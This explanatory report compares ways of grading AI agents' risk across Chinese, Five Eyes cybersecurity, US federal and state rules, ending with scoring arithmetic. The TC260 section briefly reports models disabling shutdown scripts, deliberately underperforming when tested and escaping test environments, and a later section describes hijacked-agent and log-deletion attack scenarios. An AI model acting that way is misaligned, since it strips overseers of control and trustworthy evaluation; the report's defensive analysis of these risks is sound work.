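The measures and the Opinions are easy to confuse. The law firm Latham & Watkins reports that five bodies published the measures on 10 April, and three of them also issued the Opinions. Both documents deal with emotional dependence on AI. The word "agent" adds to the confusion, because Chinese chatbot companies also use it for custom characters that users create. Chen (2026), in *Are we human?*, reports that ByteDance and Alibaba moved to disable such humanlike agents in their Doubao and Qwen apps shortly before 15 July. Someone who read that the companies were switching off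 "agents" because of new rules could easily have assumed those rules were the Opinions.

Chinese commentators also treat the Opinions as policy. In *Standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, a digest of reactions in China, the lawyer Wang Xinrui of Shihui Partners calls them a supporting document to the State Council's AI plan of August 2025. Wang thinks they are aimed at governments, public institutions, state-owned companies and large platforms, which now have rules for running pilots and building infrastructure. Legislation is supposed to follow, and the State Council called for faster progress on it in its work plan for 2026.

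A state-owned hospital choosing an agent will probably still pay close attention to the Opinions, because the bodies that issued them are also regulators. But the Opinions do not have the force of a statute, so a regulator could punish a company for ignoring the three kinds of decision only under some other law, for instance on personal data or cybersecurity.

Autonomy may also already affect liability in Chinese courts. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, describes an opinion from the Supreme People's Court under which the provider of generative AI software is liable only if it was at fault. The official commentary adds that greater autonomy raises the duty of care of developers and providers relative to users, and the standard is stricter for robots and other AI with a physical body. This is close to what Soder and colleagues propose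 for Europe. The approach makes autonomy a factor when a court decides who pays after something has gone wrong, but it does not assign the agent a risk level beforehand.

### Grading in the AI Safety Governance Framework

China's more general scheme for grading AI risk comes from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, which has published a version of its AI Safety Governance Framework each year since 2024. The 2025 version introduced principles for grading risks, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) followed on 14 September. It grades risk by factors such as the application scenario, level of intelligence and scale of use, then matches safeguards to the grade. Its appendices cover the grading principles and how to manage risks from agents.

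Scale is a useful addition to the Opinions' two criteria. Suppose a booking agent makes a wrong payment once in every 100,000 bookings. The same agent, with the same permissions, would make one wrong payment a century in an office that books 1,000 trips a year, and 500 a year in a phone app that handles 50 million bookings annually. A rating system applied to one deployment at a time would give both the same rating.

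"Level of intelligence" is less helpful for classifying agents because it sounds closer to capability than to autonomy, and Feng and colleagues treat the two as separate. The three named dimensions don't include reversibility, though the list is open-ended.

TC260 instead covers permissions in its list of agent risks, which begins with misuse of identities and permissions. Attackers may steal an agent's credentials or impersonate it, or its owner may grant it too many permissions, so that it calls tools or opens data it shouldn't. The other risks are faulty planning (such as misreading what the user wants), compromised tools, and memory that someone has corrupted or stolen.

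Views in China differ somewhat on how far permissions can be relied on. According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese experts think that fears of agents escaping control assume "unlimited resources and unlimited permissions", and that people can always impose hard limits through computing quotas, credit ceilings, access rights and shutdown mechanisms. TC260 is less confident, citing industry reports of models that changed or disabled shutdown scripts to keep working, and of models that deliberately performed worse once they noticed they were being tested. In other cases, models exploited flaws in a test environment and broke into real systems outside it. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, had already found growing concern about loss of control in Chinese plans for AI standards.

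If these reports are right, an agent may be able to reach more than its official permissions allow. That weakens any classification based on permissions, including the rule that agents must stay within their authorisation. Permissions are still useful, because most agents presumably stay within them most of the time, but somebody has to test whether the limits hold.

The framework is voluntary. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the law professor Wen Yuheng describes it as a benchmark that regulators may follow when supervising AI products.

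### Standards and sector guides for agents

The most explicit set of levels for agents since May 2026 grades how well an agent is protected. It comes from a guide for assistant agents, described in *《智能助手类智能体安全分级规范与建设指南》发布* (Cao and Xiang, 2026). Xinhuanet, the state news agency's website, released the guide on 10 June with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, and other organisations.

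| Level | Name | Security the agent must have |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Basic | Minimum compliance and basic protection |
| L2 | Advanced | Basic protection plus auditing, enough for routine threats |
| L3 | Autonomous | Protection over the whole life cycle, against medium and high-level threats |
| L4 | Collaborative | Protection across several agents, devices and organisations |
| L5 | Self-governing | Defence in depth and traceable audits, against advanced and persistent attackers |

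A higher level means better security, though the names look like levels of autonomy. An L5 agent could be a trading system or a recipe assistant, provided it is well defended. Buyers are supposed to judge the risk of their own setting, then choose an agent with a matching level. Assessors check the level through documents, configuration reviews and simulated attacks.

The guide also links the two classifications in the Opinions by using the sector to determine which decisions need a person. In finance, someone must review every operation involving money. In healthcare, an agent's advice must not replace a licensed doctor's. High-risk operations need human review in any sector. The guide also stresses reliable knowledge bases, and the team behind it recommends Xinhua's own material as a source for them, so Xinhuanet has an interest in that advice.

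*司法领域智能体技术应用指南* (Meng and Liu, 2026), a guide to using agents in courts written for a Shenzhen court and three research institutions, comes closer to showing what a reserved decision might be. It allows agents only to assist, and warns that careless use could hollow out judges' core powers. It describes agents as well suited to repetitive jobs such as entering data, answering simple queries and delivering court documents in bulk. Document delivery shows why reversibility would be a useful criterion. Delivering a judgment can start the period for an appeal, so if it goes to the wrong address, someone might lose the chance to appeal before anybody notices.

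National standards work has concentrated on connecting and securing agents. Ma reports in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* that the standards authorities approved eight guidance documents on how agents identify themselves, describe what they can do, find each other and call tools. These documents do not grade risk, but they could support a classification later, because a regulator can hardly check an agent's permissions without knowing which agent it is.

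On 1 July, TC260 issued security guidelines for organisations that deploy or use agents, according to Digital Policy Alert. Hong Kong's privacy regulator based a checklist on them in August, in which it tells users to define why an agent needs personal data, avoid agents with obvious and unreasonable security risks, and download installation files only from official sources (PCPD, 2026). On 29 July, TC260 opened a two-week consultation on two drafts, one about AI browsers and the other about how agents interact, according to USITO (2026), a trade group for American technology companies in China.

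For lower-risk agents, much depends on voluntary agreements between companies. In July, Baidu and other internet firms signed a pact on agents and personal data, reported in TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). On 4 November, 20 organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, launched a broader convention on developing agents. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists its eight commitments, which range from stronger security and user protection to faster adoption in industry. The commitments are too general for a company to work out which actions its office agent may take alone. CAICT, which led the group, belongs to the industry ministry that co-wrote the Opinions, so this self-regulation is fairly close to the government.

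## Why do cybersecurity agencies classify an agent's permissions and actions?

Cybersecurity agencies want to know how much damage an agent could do if it malfunctioned or an attacker took control of it. An attacker who hijacks a purchasing agent can use it for purposes its owner never intended, but only within its permissions. The agencies therefore look first at the agent's permissions, then at the individual actions those permissions allow.

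Cybersecurity agencies' main guidance on AI agents is "Careful adoption of agentic AI services". The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026), part of the Australian Signals Directorate, published it on 1 May 2026 with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

### How privileges limit the damage

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners claim that an agent's privileges determine its risk. They give the example of an organisation whose agent approves purchases and writes to suppliers. To avoid delays, the organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. It checks these permissions only when it installs the agent. Over time, other agents begin to rely on the purchasing agent and trust whatever it does.

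An attacker then breaks into a minor tool connected to the agent. The tool looks low-risk, but it gives the attacker all of the agent's privileges, including the ability to change contracts and approve payments. No alarm goes off, and the logs look normal because they record a trusted agent doing things it is allowed to do. When someone with few privileges gets a program with more privileges to act for them, security specialists call it a "confused deputy" problem.

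Some simple arithmetic shows why the agencies focus on privileges. Let I(a) be the harm from a wrongful action a, and p(a) the expected number of times a month that the agent takes that action by mistake. In ordinary work,

expected monthly harm = Σ p(a) × I(a).

An attacker doesn't act at random but picks the most damaging action available, so the harm from one hijacked action can be as high as

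max I(a), over all permitted actions a.

Suppose the purchasing agent handles 1,000 invoices a month and gets one wrong on average, for an expected loss of $200 a month. If the agent can approve payments of up to $500,000, an attacker could steal that much with one request. Lowering the limit to $5,000 would hardly change the expected loss from mistakes, but it would cut the most an attacker could steal in one payment by 99%. The organisation would also need a cap on total payments, because an attacker could send many small ones.

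Privileges therefore determine the maximum harm an agent can do, but are a much weaker guide to how likely that harm is. The agencies also recognise this, warning that every outside data source and tool gives attackers another way in.

An agent can also have more access than its formal permissions suggest. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations over the summer. In most cases they used basic methods, such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. An assessor who looks only at the permissions an organisation meant to grant will miss the access an agent could gain from, for example, a password left in a shared folder.

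Permissions also go out of date. In another of the agencies' examples, a customer support agent relies on permission decisions stored when it started up. An attacker who takes over its scheduling component can use account functions that should need a new check each time. The agencies recommend checking an agent's identity and permissions at every request, which is stricter than reviewing its risk once a year.

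### Why a security agency cares less about purpose

The EU's AI Act protects people's safety and rights, so a system's purpose, such as assessing job applicants or ordering furniture, matters a great deal. Cybersecurity agencies try to protect systems and data from misuse, and it is hard to tell from an agent's purpose how someone could misuse it.

One of the agencies' examples is an agent that installs software updates on company devices. Its purpose is harmless and even improves security, but the company has given it permission to write to almost any file. A malicious employee asks it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", which record network traffic and might reveal an attack. The agent installs the patch and deletes the logs, which its permissions allow but the employee's do not.

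Such misuse would not change the agent's classification under the AI Act, but it gives a security team a reason to remove the agent's access to the logs. The team does not need to decide first whether the employee was malicious or the agent misunderstood a request, because the restriction helps in both cases.

But classifying agents by privilege also misses some risks. The bank's read-only overdraft agent is high-risk under the AI Act. A security review might object to its access to payment data but would find little else wrong. Yet the agent could recommend refusing overdrafts to people in poorer districts for years without being attacked, malfunctioning or exceeding its permissions.

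### Sorting actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility

Limiting privileges is not enough if the agent needs some dangerous ones to do its job. A purchasing agent that can never place an order isn't much use. The agencies therefore recommend classifying its actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and choosing safeguards to match. They do not provide a worked example, but part of the result for the purchasing agent might look like this:

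| Action | What could go wrong | Can anyone undo it? | Suitable safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft an order | Wrong item or quantity | Yes, until somebody sends it | Logging |
| Change a supplier's bank details | The next payment goes to a thief | Only until the next payment | Human approval |
| Approve a large payment | The company loses the money | Perhaps, if the bank acts quickly | Human approval |
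| Delete audit logs | Nobody can trace an attack | Only if there is a copy | Hold the request until a person reviews it |

The table leaves out likelihood because the agencies don't specify what they mean by it. It could mean how often the agent takes an action, how often it does so wrongly, or how attractive the action is to an attacker. Paying invoices is very common, rarely goes wrong by accident and is an obvious target, so its likelihood depends on which meaning is used.

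The guidance also has no scale for any of the three criteria. It mentions "moderate stakes" and "high stakes" actions but doesn't define either. One company could treat a $10,000 payment as moderate and another as high, and both would be following the advice. This lets a village school and a bank set different thresholds, but it makes it hard for an auditor to say that a company has classified its actions wrongly.

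Sorting actions one at a time can also miss harmful combinations, as when Agent B moved old orders into a trash folder and then shortened the folder's holding time. The agencies warn that agents may chain actions in unexpected sequences, and say that analysing components separately is insufficient. For a fuller analysis, they recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety engineering method that looks for harmful interactions between the parts of a system, including the people. This method takes considerably more work than filling in a table, and smaller organisations may not have anyone who can do it.

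### Human approval and gradual expansion

The agencies want a person to approve any high-impact action before the agent carries it out. They suggest checkpoints before actions where a mistake would do serious damage, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records.

The people who design or operate the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Otherwise, a prompt injection that causes the agent to make a payment could also make it treat the payment as routine and skip approval. For a similar reason, the agencies say agents must not be able to change their own privileges.

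For moderate-stakes actions, the agencies recommend that several agents agree before one of them acts. For high-stakes actions, they recommend a person's approval as well. Agreement between agents is probably a weak safeguard if they all run on the same model, because the same text could manipulate all of them. The agencies also warn that a compromised agent can exploit trust and consensus among agents.

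A little evidence suggests that human involvement helps. According to ICAEW, an accountancy body, the UK's AI Security Institute found in an incident report that human review and good security practice were critical to limiting the damage in a test case. But the agencies warn that agents can act faster than people can monitor them, so reviewers may not be able to keep up if an organisation requires approval for too many actions.

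An agent's classification can change. The agencies recommend starting with little access and autonomy, increasing both in stages, and reducing them again after failures. The purchasing agent might first draft orders, then place small ones with known suppliers, and only later deal with new suppliers.

It is difficult to know when an agent is ready for the next stage. Suppose it has placed 300 orders without a mistake. If p is its true error rate and the orders are independent, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This is still 5% when p is about 1%, so the record is not enough to confidently rule out one bad order in a hundred. It is even weaker evidence about attacks, because a month without attacks does not show how the agent would respond to one.

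The agencies also note that agents may behave differently during formal testing, and that gaps in current evaluation methods can make it "nearly impossible" to validate agents' security reliably. This is a good reason to expand slowly, but it also means an organisation may never have strong evidence that it is safe to expand.

### The UK's interim advice

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which co-wrote the five-country guidance, published more detailed advice in a blog post on 20 August 2026. The post, *Managing the cyber risk of agentic AI*, followed several incidents in which AI systems took unauthorised actions. The advice is interim, and Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will eventually replace it. That guidance had not appeared by early December.

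The NCSC advises organisations to decide how much autonomy an agent needs and how much risk they will accept before they choose technical controls. A company that starts with the controls may give the agent as much autonomy as those controls seem to make safe, even if the task needs much less. An agent that only compares suppliers' prices, for instance, doesn't need to be able to pay anyone.

Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, describes three degrees of human involvement:

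- **Human in the loop:** a person approves actions before they happen.
- **Human on the loop:** a person monitors the agent and can intervene.
- **Human out of the loop:** the agent works without human review.

These roughly match the top three levels of the OECD's scale, but the labels are easy to mix up. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) seems to use "on the loop" for an agent that needs approval for every step, which Turner calls "in the loop". An organisation should therefore write down what the person does, not just the label.

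The NCSC uses the term "blast radius" for everything an agent could affect if it malfunctioned or an attacker took it over. This includes its credentials, any sessions where it is already logged in, and the systems it reaches indirectly. To keep the blast radius small, the NCSC recommends always running agents in a sandbox and sets out four levels of network restriction.

| Level | What the agent can reach |
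|---|---|
| 1 | The whole internet |
| 2 | Only destinations on an approved list |
| 3 | Only the service that runs its AI model |
| 4 | Nothing outside the sandbox, which contains the model |

A higher level here means a more restricted agent, unlike on most of the scales for autonomy and access. This is one of the few parts of the security agencies' advice where two assessors would probably get the same answer, because they can check the network settings.

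Heaton argues that a list of approved web addresses stops a read-only agent from leaking data. That would prevent Agent A's leak of phone numbers. But if Agent A has to look at applicants' online portfolios, nobody can list all the addresses in advance. For cases like this, the NCSC suggests a proxy, a program that checks the agent's traffic and can ask a person to approve connections outside the agreed boundaries. The recruiter would find it difficult to judge whether an unfamiliar web address is safe, so it may be better to do without the portfolio tool.

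The NCSC also wants organisations to be able to halt an agent immediately. Stopping the agent's process may not be enough, so they may also have to cut off its network access and its connection to the model. Recovery needs separate planning. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that American agencies have since listed ten voluntary practices, including recovery, for dealing with rogue agents.

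In September, the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, a post about using agents for cyber defence, added five criteria for judging single actions: reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. For example, isolating one employee's laptop has a small reach and is easy to reverse. A new firewall rule for the whole company has a much larger reach and could stop the business from working before anyone removes it. Like the five-country guidance, the framework covers reversibility, but it also separates how many systems an action affects from how important those systems are.

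### Can organisations keep agents to low-risk tasks?

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), a version of the guidance last modified on 10 September, keeps the advice to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

Many organisations already use agents for more than low-risk tasks. According to the guidance, agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, where they support mission-critical work. Anthropic's sample of real tool calls included agents that retrieve patients' medical records. If everyone kept to low-risk tasks, much of the guidance would be unnecessary, since there would be no critical records to delete and no high-stakes actions to approve.

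The advice is probably best read as a starting point. The agencies conclude that organisations should begin with low-risk tasks and, until security practices and standards mature, put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. The NCSC's summary, reprinted by New Business, likewise recommends starting with small pilots and expanding only after building confidence. But neither document says how mature the standards must be, or what would justify moving on to sensitive work.

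It is also unclear whether "low-risk" describes a task before or after safeguards. A hospital might use an agent to draft referral letters from patients' records. It could let the agent open only the records of that day's patients, block every connection except the one to the model, and have a doctor check and send each letter. An attacker could then do far less damage, but the records would be just as sensitive. On a literal reading, the hospital should stop using the agent, however good its safeguards are.

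The NCSC has another test that is more useful for such a hospital. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* quotes it as saying that an agent is not ready for deployment if the organisation can't "understand, monitor or contain" its actions. The hospital can check whether it has contained the agent and whether someone reads the logs. Understanding the agent's actions is harder because the workings of advanced models are, according to the NCSC itself, notoriously difficult to interpret. Hardly any agent would pass if the organisation had to explain why the model chose each action, so the test is workable only if understanding means knowing what the agent did and what it could do next.

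Restricting an agent also makes it less useful. *CISOs Race to Control AI Agents Without Destroying Their Value* (Townsend, 2026) describes security leaders struggling to stop agents with too many privileges from causing unintended harm. A company that has reorganised its purchasing department around an agent can't easily go back to letting it only draft orders.

The NCSC faces the same problem because it plans to use agents for high-risk, sensitive work. In its planned national defence system, Cyber Shield, some agents would look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure and others would defend against attacks in real time. The organisations that own the infrastructure would control the agents, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*, but Computer Weekly reports that the agents would not necessarily need human intervention.

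The plan does not quite contradict the advice, because the NCSC intends to test the system before expanding it and has set no timeline. Fully autonomous repair of security flaws, which the system would need, does not exist yet. But the plan shows that waiting for human approval can also cause irreversible harm, a risk the five-country guidance largely leaves out when it recommends such approval. If an attacker needs ten minutes to copy a database and an engineer needs an hour to approve the response, the attacker will have the data before the response begins.

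Dave Chismon, the NCSC official who wrote the September post, still thinks a person has to judge each defensive action and be accountable for it. A bad patch or firewall rule can cause the same disruption as an attack, and software often has no clear way to measure whether a defence has worked. He considers safe autonomous defence an unsolved problem and recommends starting with tasks such as summarising reports of new threats for human analysts.

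## Which criteria apply in the United States?

No U.S. federal law assigns AI agents a risk level. Federal agencies must decide whether their own uses of AI are "high-impact", and older security rules require them to grade the information an agent can access. For private companies, the closest equivalents are state laws on automated decisions about people. Autonomy affects the result under some of these rules, usually indirectly, while reversibility hardly appears in them.

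The White House has shown little interest in a general classification. Its June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, criticises "overly burdensome regulation". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. According to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), the order encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. Early access to a model does not help a company decide which permissions to give an agent. American agencies co-wrote the five-country security guidance, which is only advisory.

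### When is a federal agency's AI "high-impact"?

The main rules for federal agencies come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office. OMB set them out in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum known as M-25-21. It replaced a Biden administration memorandum, which had separate categories for AI that affects people's rights and AI that affects their safety. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explains that OMB merged the two into one category, "high-impact AI".

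AI is high-impact if its output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of six interests:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
- health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
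- strategic assets, including high-value property and sensitive government information

The last item makes this definition broader than the EU's list of high-risk uses in one respect. Suppose a department's agent manages sensitive procurement files and deletes those it classifies as out of date. It makes no decisions about people, but a mistaken deletion could destroy sensitive information, so the department could reasonably call the agent high-impact. The furniture maker's agent raises a similar problem, but M-25-21 applies only to federal agencies.

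OMB also names 15 categories that agencies must presume to be high-impact. They include safety-critical functions of infrastructure, robots that could seriously injure someone, decisions on benefits, and federal hiring. An official can overcome the presumption by explaining in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why a particular use does not meet the definition.

OMB has no separate test for autonomy. Its definition of AI includes systems with full, partial or no autonomy, and a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees it. But autonomy can affect whether an agent's output is a "principal basis" for an action. If an agent stops a claimant's payments and nobody looks at the file, its output is the only basis for doing so, but the output is arguably not a principal basis if a caseworker studies the file and independently reaches the same conclusion.

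System access isn't in the definition either, though an official can hardly judge an agent's possible effects without knowing what it can access. Access may also matter later, because agencies must reassess high-impact AI after significant modifications. These include changes in function that make earlier evaluations misleading, so giving a read-only agent permission to edit records would probably qualify.

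Reversibility is missing from both the definition and OMB's list of seven factors that can create or worsen risks. An official may consider permanent harm more "significant" than temporary harm, but OMB does not require this.

Agencies must test high-impact AI before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. People affected by its decisions must have access to a timely human review and, when appropriate, an appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to put these practices in place, and must stop using high-impact AI that doesn't comply unless the chief AI officer grants a waiver.

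Pilot programs are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. This exemption suits chatbots better than agents. Even in a two-week trial with five users, an agent with an administrator's password could delete a whole department's records on the first day.

### How much human review is enough?

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, gives the most detailed reading of "principal basis". OPM's memorandum *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (27 August 2026) applies M-25-21 to common hiring tasks. It gives OPM's views, developed in consultation with OMB, and leaves each agency to decide for itself.

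The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) generally does not consider an AI output a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the evidence, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the result. Agencies must presume that résumé screening, for example, is high-impact, but it typically is not if an official reviews the whole application and justifies the decision from the applicant's own documents. OPM describes the test as "functional, not formal", so the use is high-impact if officials merely ratify what the AI produced.

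OPM's test depends on how the reviewer does the job, so it is more demanding than checking whether somebody clicks "approve". GovTech's framework in Singapore counts any human approval in full, while the European Commission disregards human approval when classifying a system.

A proper review takes up much of the time that AI was supposed to save. If a vacancy attracts 600 applicants and an official needs ten minutes for each application, the review takes 100 hours. Reading only the AI's summaries might take ten hours, but then the summaries would probably be the principal basis for the decision. Agencies have to cut their average hiring time to 80 days, which is partly why OPM is promoting AI, and this gives officials a strong reason to skim.

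Some agencies may not have enough people for the longer review, according to an IT official at the Department of Agriculture cited in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026). On OPM's reading, a hiring agent could become high-impact because its reviewers got busier, even if its code and permissions stayed the same. Whoever wrote the original determination might never learn that this had happened.

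Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, raises the more basic objection in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) that a tool can have a large influence on an outcome and still not count as high-impact. His main example is AI that assesses, summarises and makes recommendations about candidates. An official who reads the whole file after seeing a recommendation to reject may well read it differently. Anex-Ries adds that agencies have often concluded that AI is not high-impact if it doesn't make the decision directly. He still considers the memorandum a generally positive step because it gives agencies clear instructions.

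### Low, moderate and high impact levels

M-25-21 leaves in place the security review that federal information systems must pass before they go into use. That review uses three impact levels from FIPS 199, a 2004 federal standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Despite the similar name, these levels are unrelated to "high-impact AI".

An agency considers three kinds of failure: someone sees information they shouldn't (a loss of confidentiality), someone wrongly changes or destroys it (integrity), or people cannot use it when they need it (availability). The level for each is low if the harm would be limited, moderate if it would be serious, and high if it would be severe or catastrophic, for example if somebody could die. Under a companion standard, the system as a whole takes the highest of the three:

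system level = max(confidentiality, integrity, availability).

Suppose a federal hospital sets up an agent to answer visitors' questions, and then keeps finding new work for it. If the hospital treats the agent and the information it uses as one system, the levels might change like this:

| What the agent does | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | System level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives out visiting hours | Low | Low | Low | Low |
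| Also looks up patients' records | Moderate | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Also changes medication orders | Moderate | High | Moderate | High |

The level determines which baseline, or set of security controls, the hospital starts from. NIST's Risk Management Framework then requires the hospital to adapt and test the controls, ask a senior official to authorise the system, and keep monitoring it. Least privilege, which means giving each account only the access it needs, is in the moderate and high baselines but not the low one. A hospital that followed only the low baseline could therefore give its visiting-hours agent far more access than the job requires, and an attacker might be able to use that access to get into a more important system.

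The levels are a good guide to the value of the information an agent can reach, but a poor guide to what the agent can do with it. For example, a hospital's medication orders need protection from tampering whether or not an agent can edit them. If the hospital counts the agent as part of the medication system, a version that can only read orders gets the same high level as one that can change them. Hospitals also have some freedom to decide where one system ends and another begins, so two hospitals could give identical agents different levels.

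FIPS 199 bases a system's impact level on how bad a failure could be, regardless of how likely it is. Autonomy does not affect the level either, so requiring a doctor to approve every change would not lower it. Reversibility matters a little, because FIPS 199 considers how long a failure would disrupt an organisation's work. A crash that engineers can fix in ten minutes therefore counts for less than one that lasts a month.

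### What has NIST issued on agents?

NIST's best-known guidance on AI, the AI Risk Management Framework (2023), is voluntary and has no risk levels. It helps organisations identify, measure and manage risks but, like Singapore's IMDA, lets them decide how much risk to tolerate.

NIST's work on agents is more recent and mostly concerns security. In January 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that works with AI companies, asked for evidence in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) finds that the most common request in the replies was to add material on agents to existing frameworks instead of creating a new one. Amazon, Microsoft and several industry groups asked for this. These companies would find an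 extension easier to follow because they already use the existing frameworks, but the federal agencies that would have to apply it already use them too.

In February, CAISI launched a broader programme. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes three areas of work: helping industry develop standards, supporting open protocols that let agents work together, and researching agents' identity and security. NIST also asked for comments on a concept paper about identity and authorisation. Work on identity is useful groundwork for controlling access, because if an agent uses an employee's account, a security team may be unable to tell from the logs whether the agent or the employee deleted a file. But the initiative aims to produce voluntary guidelines, and none of its three areas covers assigning risk levels.

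The project most relevant to federal agencies would adapt NIST's security controls to agents through overlays. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* explains that an overlay is a ready-made set of controls and guidance that adapts a baseline to a particular kind of system. NIST plans one overlay for single agents and another for several agents working together. ExecutiveGov gives an office assistant that creates calendar entries as an example of the systems NIST has in mind.

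Neither agent overlay seems to be available yet. NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed both as proposed in late October 2026. The only draft overlay on the page was a January outline for predictive AI. The project was renamed because an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that existing legal definitions remain unchanged for now.

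Even when finished, the agent overlays will probably not create their own risk levels. An agency would still grade its system as low, moderate or high impact, then use the overlay to choose controls. But an overlay could require least privilege for every agent, including those in low-impact systems.

### State laws on decisions about people

In 2024, Colorado passed a law to regulate "high-risk" AI systems, much as the EU does. It was the first comprehensive state AI law, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*, but it never took effect. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026. The governor signed a narrower replacement on 14 May. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the replacement takes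 effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it.

Colorado's new law covers an agent only if it processes personal data and produces an output such as a prediction, ranking, score or recommendation, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The output must also "materially influence" a consequential decision, which the National Law Review explains as playing a meaningful role in it. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) lists the areas where a decision counts as consequential, including employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, education and essential government services. The law's main duties concern notice, record-keeping and human review, and it no longer requires companies to run a broad risk management programme for such systems.

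California's rules on automated decisions depend more on autonomy. The state approved them on 23 September 2025, according to Skadden's *California Finalizes CPPA Regulations* (2025). They cover technology that processes personal information and replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. The California Privacy Protection Agency, which wrote the rules, says the duties apply only to significant decisions made without human involvement. Consumers can opt out of some of these decisions and ask how a company uses the technology.

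California's rules define human involvement fairly strictly. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* explains that the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other information, and have the authority to change the decision. A reviewer who approves everything without reading it would not meet this standard.

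Suppose a property company uses an agent to read rental applications and recommend tenants, and a trained manager studies each application and sometimes overrules the agent. Colorado's rules probably cover the agent, because its recommendations still play a meaningful role. California's rules do not, but they would if the company followed the agent's recommendations without a manager's review.

| Rule | What brings an agent under it | What human review changes |
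|---|---|---|
| M-25-21, for federal agencies | Its output is a principal basis for a decision or action that affects one of the six interests | Independent review can take the agent out of the high-impact category |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Its output materially influences a consequential decision about a person | Little, if the output still plays a meaningful role |
| California's rules | It makes a significant decision about a person without human involvement | Informed review by someone with authority takes the agent out of the rules |

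Neither state's test depends on whether the agent can edit files or whether anyone can undo its actions, so the furniture maker's agent would probably not meet either one.

State AI laws also face federal opposition. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order as protecting innovation from the costs of complying with varying state laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, but companies may hesitate to invest in complying with rules that might not last.

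## How do scoring methods turn criteria into a risk level?

A scoring method gives an agent a number for each criterion and then combines the numbers into a risk level. It can add or average them, look up impact and likelihood in a table, or use only the most severe factor. The same numbers can make an agent low-risk under one rule and high-risk under another.

### Averages, tables and the worst factor

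Suppose a company marks its agents from 1 to 5 on twelve factors, where 5 is the riskiest. One agent's only job is to destroy the encryption keys of old archives, which makes the archives permanently unreadable. It follows a fixed procedure in a single system, so it gets a 1 on eleven factors and a 5 on reversibility. Its average is

(11 × 1 + 5) / 12 ≈ 1.33.

This is close to the lowest possible average. An agent with a 2 on four factors and a 1 on the other eight also averages 1.33, although it has no severe factor. Adding the points instead of averaging them doesn't help, since both agents total 16. The problem gets worse as the company adds factors. With 24 factors, and a 1 on each new one, the key-destroying agent would average only 1.17.

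The company could give reversibility more weight. But for the single 5 to pull the average up to 3, the middle of the scale, its weight w would have to satisfy

(11 + 5w) / (11 + w) ≥ 3,

which means w ≥ 11. Reversibility would have to count as much as the other eleven factors together, and the company would then have the same problem with an agent whose only bad mark is for data access.

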